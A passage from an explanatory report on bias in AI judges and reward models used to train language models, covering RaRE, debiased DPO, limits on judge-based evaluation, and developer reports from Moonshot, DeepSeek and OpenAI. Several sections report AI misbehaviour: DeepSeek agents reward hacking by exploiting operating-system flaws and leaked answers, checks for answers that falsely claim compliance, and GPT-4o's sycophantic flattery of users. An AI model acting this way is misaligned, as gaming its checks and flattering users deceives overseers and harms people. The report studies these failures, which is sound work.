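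RaRE also drops answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical runs, the cut-off was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points. RaRE replaces the reward for a dropped answer with the average reward of the answers it keeps from the same group. The dropped answer's advantage is then zero, so the answer has no effect on the update.

The table gives scores on HealthBench, first with the usual GPT-4o-mini grader and then with GLM-5.3-Flash, which took no part in training.

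| Judges | How RaRE's parts were used | HealthBench | Regraded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 | not reported |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights | 0.330 | not reported |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, with dropping | 0.295 | not reported |
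| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights and dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The full method beat the best single judge by 0.025 and kept most of that lead under the independent grader. Judging cost $4.46 per run, compared with $18.42 when GPT-4o was the only judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge scored 0.335.

The plain average's score of 0.307 is a poor baseline for the full method's 0.364 because it comes from a different pair of judges, which includes the weakest of the five. Dropping disagreements seemed to help that pair, but after regrading, the resulting policy scored below the one trained with DeepSeek alone. With the other pair, a plain average with dropping did worse than either judge alone. Liu and colleagues consider this step the most important part of RaRE, but when they used it with GPT-4o-mini as the only source of rewards, the score rose by only 0.003.

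The results also vary more than the method can easily explain. For Gemini and DeepSeek, on a sample of 1,000 questions, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.330 with a cut-off of 30%, and only 0.273 with a cut-off of 35%, which removed just 2% of the answers. Chance differences between training runs are a more plausible cause of that drop than the removal of so few answers. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of questions but not for differences between runs. On GPQA Diamond, with five training runs per method, RaRE's lead over the best single judge (41.2% to 40.6%) was not significant.

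Dropping an answer can also remove a deserved penalty. In the runs where GPT-4o-mini was far more lenient than a DeepSeek judge, using DeepSeek alone would have penalized the policy for the bone-marrow answer that contradicted its rubric. Because the answer was dropped, it had no effect on the policy.

If both judges make the same mistake, they agree, and RaRE passes the mistake on. This may have happened on 132 HealthBench questions about clear medical emergencies, where the policies from all five single judges and both combinations scored below the untrained model, with RaRE down by 0.034. The rubrics or the training questions could also be responsible. Adding more judges probably wouldn't help much, given the earlier finding that nine leading judges are worth about two independent ones.

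Feuer and colleagues limit the effect of measured biases by shrinking a judge's scores and adding random noise to them. They tested this only for ranking models, not for training them. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would undo the shrinking, and the noise would average out over many answers, leaving the bias in place.

### Adding human labels to the loss

Human labels supply information that a judge's verdicts lack, and a few can be enough to decide whether a correction is safe to use. Xu and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts with a small set of trusted labels, and applied a length correction only if the corrected verdicts agreed with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones did. With 10 or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 labels, it applied helpful corrections only 59% of the time.

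Xia and colleagues put human labels into the training loss itself, in a method called debiased DPO. For a pair of answers, let *m* be the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's. If the labels favour the first answer with probability *p*, the average DPO loss for that pair is

$$\log(1 + e^{m}) - p\,m$$

which is lowest when σ(*m*) = *p*. The source of the labels affects only *p*. If the judge's probability is *p*_J and people's is *p*_H, using the judge adds −(*p*_J − *p*_H)*m* to the loss. Suppose *m* is the lead of the longer answer, and people choose it half the time while the judge chooses it 62% of the time. The judge's labels teach the policy a lead of about 0.5 for length. Subtracting −0.12*m* from the loss brings the best value of *m* back to zero.

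Nobody knows *p*_H for each pair, so debiased DPO estimates the difference from *n* pairs that both people and the judge have labelled, and applies it to the loss on *N* pairs labelled by the judge:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals *m* or −*m*, and subtracting it pushes the policy towards the human's choice. The weight *w* is the probability of both answers under the model that generated the AI-labelled set, divided by their probability under the model that generated the human-labelled set. It matters if the two sets came from different models.

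On a disputed pair, the loss pushes *m* up as strongly when *m* is large as when it is small. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by increasing *m* on the disputed pairs. In practice, the method needs either short training or a policy that learns patterns across many pairs.

Xia and colleagues also bound how far the policy's true reward can fall short of the best policy's. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

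$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert\right)$$

Here *v* measures how complex the set of possible policies is, ν is how often the judge and people disagree, and ε is a lower limit on the starting policy's answer probabilities and on the weights. Extra AI labels reduce only the term with *N*. The term with *n* depends on ν, because human labels have to correct only the disputed pairs. At 10% disagreement, 1,000 human labels reduce this term as much as 10,000 would at 100% disagreement (ν = 1). At 40%, they reduce it only as much as 2,500 would. The last term is the error in the weights, which is zero if the same known model produced both sets of answers.

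The bound shows how the shortfall shrinks but gives little indication of its size. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and dividing by an ε that small makes the bound enormous.

### What the trials of debiased DPO tested

In the main trial, a small model was trained to continue film reviews positively. GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two continuations, and its choices were used in place of human labels. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a faulty AI judge, then restored the original label for a random 20% of the pairs. A sentiment classifier compared the trained models' reviews with the starting model's. For summaries and dialogue, the original labels came from people, and a language model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. Because the comparison texts and graders differ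 between tasks, the win rates are comparable only within a row.

| Task and source of errors | Uncorrected DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO with all true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The flipped labels that Xia and colleagues describe as biased are closer to noise, which weakens preferences without reversing them. The first three rows therefore show that the method recovers well from unreliable labels, which is easier than recovering from a judge that is consistently wrong.

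The last row is a better test of bias. Its labels came from a small Qwen model that agreed only 62% of the time with a larger Qwen model used in place of human labellers. The correction closed about 60% of the gap between uncorrected training and training on all the true labels, compared with 92% for dialogue with random flips. The larger Qwen model also graded the results, so even this trial used no human judgment.

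Xia and colleagues compared debiased DPO with training on the mixed labels and with training on true labels for all pairs, but not with training on only the 20% of pairs that had true labels. The missing comparison matters because labels with 40% random errors carry very little information, so most of the gain may come from giving the true labels more weight.

Both sets of labels in debiased DPO cover a fixed collection of answers, so the correction can't account for new behavior that the policy learns. A second method from the same paper, debiased IPO, has the judge assess new answers during training and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It also reuses the old human labels, weighting them by how likely the current policy is to write each answer. These weights can become extreme. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the answer's weight grows by a factor of about 17,000.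 The method caps the weights to keep training stable, but this makes the correction less exact once the policy has changed a lot. On film reviews, debiased IPO raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4%, well below the 96.4% reached with all true labels.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies a simpler version of the same correction, used to estimate how good a model is. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers. On a sample that people have also graded, the judge passes 82% and people pass 75%. Subtracting this 7-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

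The judge makes this estimate more precise than the human grades alone would, but only up to a point. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's, the judge can stretch the human grades by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many answers it grades. No other unbiased method does better with the same random samples of pass-or-fail grades. Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's grades are right no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can at best halve the number of human grades needed.

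For example, suppose a judge grades 90% of both good and bad answers correctly. If the model's answers are right half the time, ρ² is 0.64, and 100 human grades are worth about 278. If the model's answers are right 95% of the time, ρ² is 0.25, and the same 100 grades are worth about 134. The benefit shrinks because the judge's errors come to outnumber the model's wrong answers as the model improves.

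In tests on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, adding a judge's grades to the human grades nearly always helped less than doubling the number of human grades would have, and often much less. The clear exception was a leading model grading the far weaker Llama-2-7B. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful, because a judge that agrees with them on 90% of answers can still overstate a model's score by 10 points if all its errors favor that model.

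The result covers evaluation, but the same formula applies to measuring a bias before training. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, to within 3 percentage points. If the true figure is near one half, the developer needs about 1,070 human comparisons. Using a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time, as the large PaLM 2 did on summaries, would reduce the number to about 730 if its errors were evenly spread. Collecting a thousand or so comparisons takes little work next to labelling a whole training set, and it measures people's preferences, which can't be determined from the judge's verdicts alone. The developer would need to repeat the measurement on the trained policy's answers, since a correction may have moved the bias elsewhere.

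Dorner and colleagues name two cases in which a judge could save more human grading. In the first, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human grades needed by up to a factor of four. In the second, there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator, which supports using a dedicated reward model in domains where labels already exist.

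### Which corrections need a dedicated reward model

All three corrections can work without a dedicated reward model. A length penalty applies to any numerical reward, including a prompted judge's score, and Lamparth and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO's implicit reward. Some other methods find a bias's direction inside the grader's network and subtract it. These methods need access to the grader's weights, so they don't work with judges that developers can reach only through a company's interface.

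RaRE is designed for prompted judges. Its confidence weights are calculated from the judge's probabilities for each rating, which Gemini's interface didn't provide. A scalar reward model returns a single number without these probabilities, so only the dropping step would work with reward models, and their scores would first have to be put on a common scale.

Debiased DPO needs a judge and some human labels but no reward model. A developer could use the same corrected loss to train a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with the gap between two scores in place of *m*. The human correction would then affect every reward the policy receives during GRPO. Direct feedback doesn't involve training a reward model, so the developer would have to use the human labels to adjust the judge's prompt or scores. Xia and colleagues didn't try the corrected loss on a reward model,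 and such a model would still become outdated as the policy's answers changed.

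## What developers report from their own systems

The experiments described so far mostly trained small policies on a few kinds of task. Developers of released models have to train one system for mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, and those who publish their reward designs use several graders at once. They grade checkable answers with programs and open-ended answers mostly with a language model trained to judge. A grader without that training is therefore less common in practice than the surveys' wording suggests.

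### Which grader does which job

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes in detail how the model's answers were checked during training. Mathematics, science and logic problems have known answers, and coding tasks come with tests that the model's code must pass. For instructions, a program checks requirements such as a length limit, and a language model judges the ones that need interpretation. A further check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a separate judge only to find sentences that state a fact with no support in the material the model was given.

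For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 grades its own answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics set out the company's values for the assistant, much as the constitution does in Constitutional AI, and human annotators wrote others for particular prompts. A third set is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in the grader to score well without doing the task.

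The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, but with generative reward models used more widely. They rate chat answers and the output of coding and search agents, where their ratings supplement the programs' results. The ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, and Moonshot varies the rubrics so that the policy can't overfit to one of them. Many visual tasks have their own reward formulas instead. When the model counts objects in a picture, for instance, the reward depends on how far its count is from the true one.

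DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and dropped scalar reward models, on the grounds that they need extensive human annotation.

| Report | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Graders for particular tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Known answers, tests and short programs | The policy compares its own answers, using rubrics | A trained judge of factual support |
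| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Rules | Generative reward models with several rubrics | Formulas for visual tasks, and Kimi K2 as checker for visual puzzles |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and test cases | The policy, trained as a generative reward model, using rubrics | Separate rewards for each domain |

These developers all use a specialised grader, if "specialised" means trained to grade, although in two of the three designs the grader shares its weights with the policy. Reward models trained for a single task are much rarer, and K2's judge of factual support is the only clear example.

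This evidence comes from only two companies, and each decides how much to disclose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company's reward signals are meant to measure, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It doesn't specify what kind of grader produces each signal.

### When the policy is its own judge

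In DeepSeek's design, the same model answers open-ended prompts and grades the answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability then carries over to its grading, so a small but varied set of human annotations is enough. Its description of the method does not compare this design with a separate reward model, so it is hard to say how much using one model for both tasks helps.

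A judge of this kind changes along with the policy, so it doesn't become outdated the way a distilled reward model does. But its standards can also change, which is why self-judging amplified a bias faster than a fixed judge did in the earlier worked example.

Moonshot tries to keep K2's verdicts reliable by first training it to judge on human and other preference data, then updating the judge during reinforcement learning with answers that programs have checked. If the judge tends to prefer the longer of two mathematical answers, the update counters that tendency whenever the longer one is wrong. No program can check a preference between two short stories in the same way, so the correction helps there only if what the judge learns from mathematics carries over. Moonshot believes it does, but gives no figures when describing the method. K2 can also weigh most of the rubrics against its own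 prior preferences, so any bias it already has can still affect its verdicts.

K2's update rule subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of four nearly equal rewards, the advantages would be ±0.005 instead of ±1, so a tiny bonus for length would stay tiny. This probably doesn't help on the open-ended tasks, where K2 ranks the answers and the size of each win may be lost. The rule also penalises distance from the previous version of the policy, not from the starting point, so it slows drift without limiting how far the policy can eventually move.

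### One specialist for each domain

DeepSeek avoids having one grader cover every task by training many policies. For each domain, it fine-tunes a model and then applies GRPO with that domain's own prompts and rewards. It then combines more than ten of these specialists through on-policy distillation. The final model writes answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist, by minimising

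$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where π_θ is the final model, π_E_i is specialist *i* and *w*_i is that specialist's weight. In the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, a single stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks did this job.

This is a practical answer to the concern about adapting to different tasks. It resembles the hand-picked rewards in *RLAR*, except that each reward trains its own policy. It also gives bias another way into the final model, because the formula doesn't separate a specialist's skill from its habits. If training against a judge has led the writing specialist to pad its stories, distillation will pass that habit to the final model, even though the judge never graded the final model's answers. This is an inference from the formula, not an observed case.

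### Programs as graders

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to larger and better sets of synthetic tasks, in which each task has its own way to check the result. Language models build many of these checks. For a coding task, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and writes the criteria, including tests that should fail before the work is done and pass afterwards. Another agent sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reviews their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its tests, and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and the inspection starts again.

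AI judgement therefore still affects the reward, through the models that write and inspect the tests. Confident prose doesn't affect a test's result, but a test that checks the wrong thing repeats the same error on every answer.

DeepSeek also frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the operating system, and some obtained answers that had leaked through servers for downloading software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each agent's environment could access. A dedicated reward model wouldn't have fixed these problems, because they lay in the environment.

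### Length penalties in use

Both companies penalise length, mainly to save computation and not to offset a judge's bias. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek trains with a requested effort level *b* from 1 to 100 and deducts the following from the reward of an answer that uses ℓ reasoning tokens:

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}\, \frac{\ell}{L_{\mathrm{norm}}}\right\}$$

Here *k*₀ sets the base penalty per token, τ controls how quickly that penalty falls as the effort level *b* rises, *L*_norm is a reference length and *C*_max caps the total penalty. The public service offers a low setting at *b* = 50 and a maximum at *b* = 100. If τ were 25, the penalty per token would be about 7.4 times as large at the low setting as at the maximum, up to the cap. Answers are compared only with others at the same effort level, so a short low-effort answer doesn't count against a long high-effort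 one.

Moonshot found that models trained under strict length budgets often can't make good use of extra tokens later. Its remedy for K2.5, called Toggle, alternates between allowing full-length answers and enforcing a budget only on problems the model already solves often enough. In a trial on an earlier model, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with little effect on benchmark scores. Those benchmarks include mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, which might not reveal the kind of damage Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did to open-ended factual answers.

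### How OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward

The clearest published case of a reward passing a habit to released models is ChatGPT's increased use of words such as "goblin" and "gremlin", described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff searched its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

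The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The company had instructed the model to use playful language in that personality, which could explain some of the gap without any fault in training. So it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is the right test, but the published figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

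The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. One explanation is that training raised the words' log-odds by a similar amount with and without the instructions. A word could then double from 1% to 2% of answers in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.02% in the other. OpenAI describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

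OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

The reward scores, the spread during training and the contaminated data together are strong evidence that the bias passed into the models at scale. But this was not a controlled experiment, since the company reports no training run that left out only this reward. The company also doesn't identify the grader, so we can't tell from this case whether a prompted judge or a dedicated reward model is more prone to this.

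Human graders might have given similar scores. OpenAI acknowledges that one goblin in a playful answer can be charming, but the goblins kept appearing in answer after answer. Any grader, human or AI, that reads one answer at a time will struggle to penalise a word for being overused across many answers.

### The GPT-4o update and feedback from users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

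Human feedback was probably part of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A weighted average shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and users' ratings raise it by 0.5. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.14. If they have 50%, flattery raises it by 0.10, although neither signal has changed. The actual weights aren't public, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

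OpenAI's tests before launch partly had the same flaw, because the company tried the update on a small number of users and judged it by measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those users seemed to like the new model. General tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

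An AI judge might have done better or worse than the users, probably depending on the judge, since the judges that Zhou and colleagues audited differed widely in how easily agreement with the user swayed them. OpenAI does not report a comparison between its users and an AI judge.

These two incidents also don't show how often rewards pass on unwanted habits. Users had already noticed both, which gave the company a reason to investigate and publish. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to trace, because a text search finds them. A gradual rise in confidence or a slight increase in agreeableness can't be found by searching for a keyword, and it could persist through several models without anyone connecting it to a reward.

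After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when metrics looked good. Six months later, GPT-5.1 launched with a habit of mentioning goblins, which no sycophancy test would have caught.
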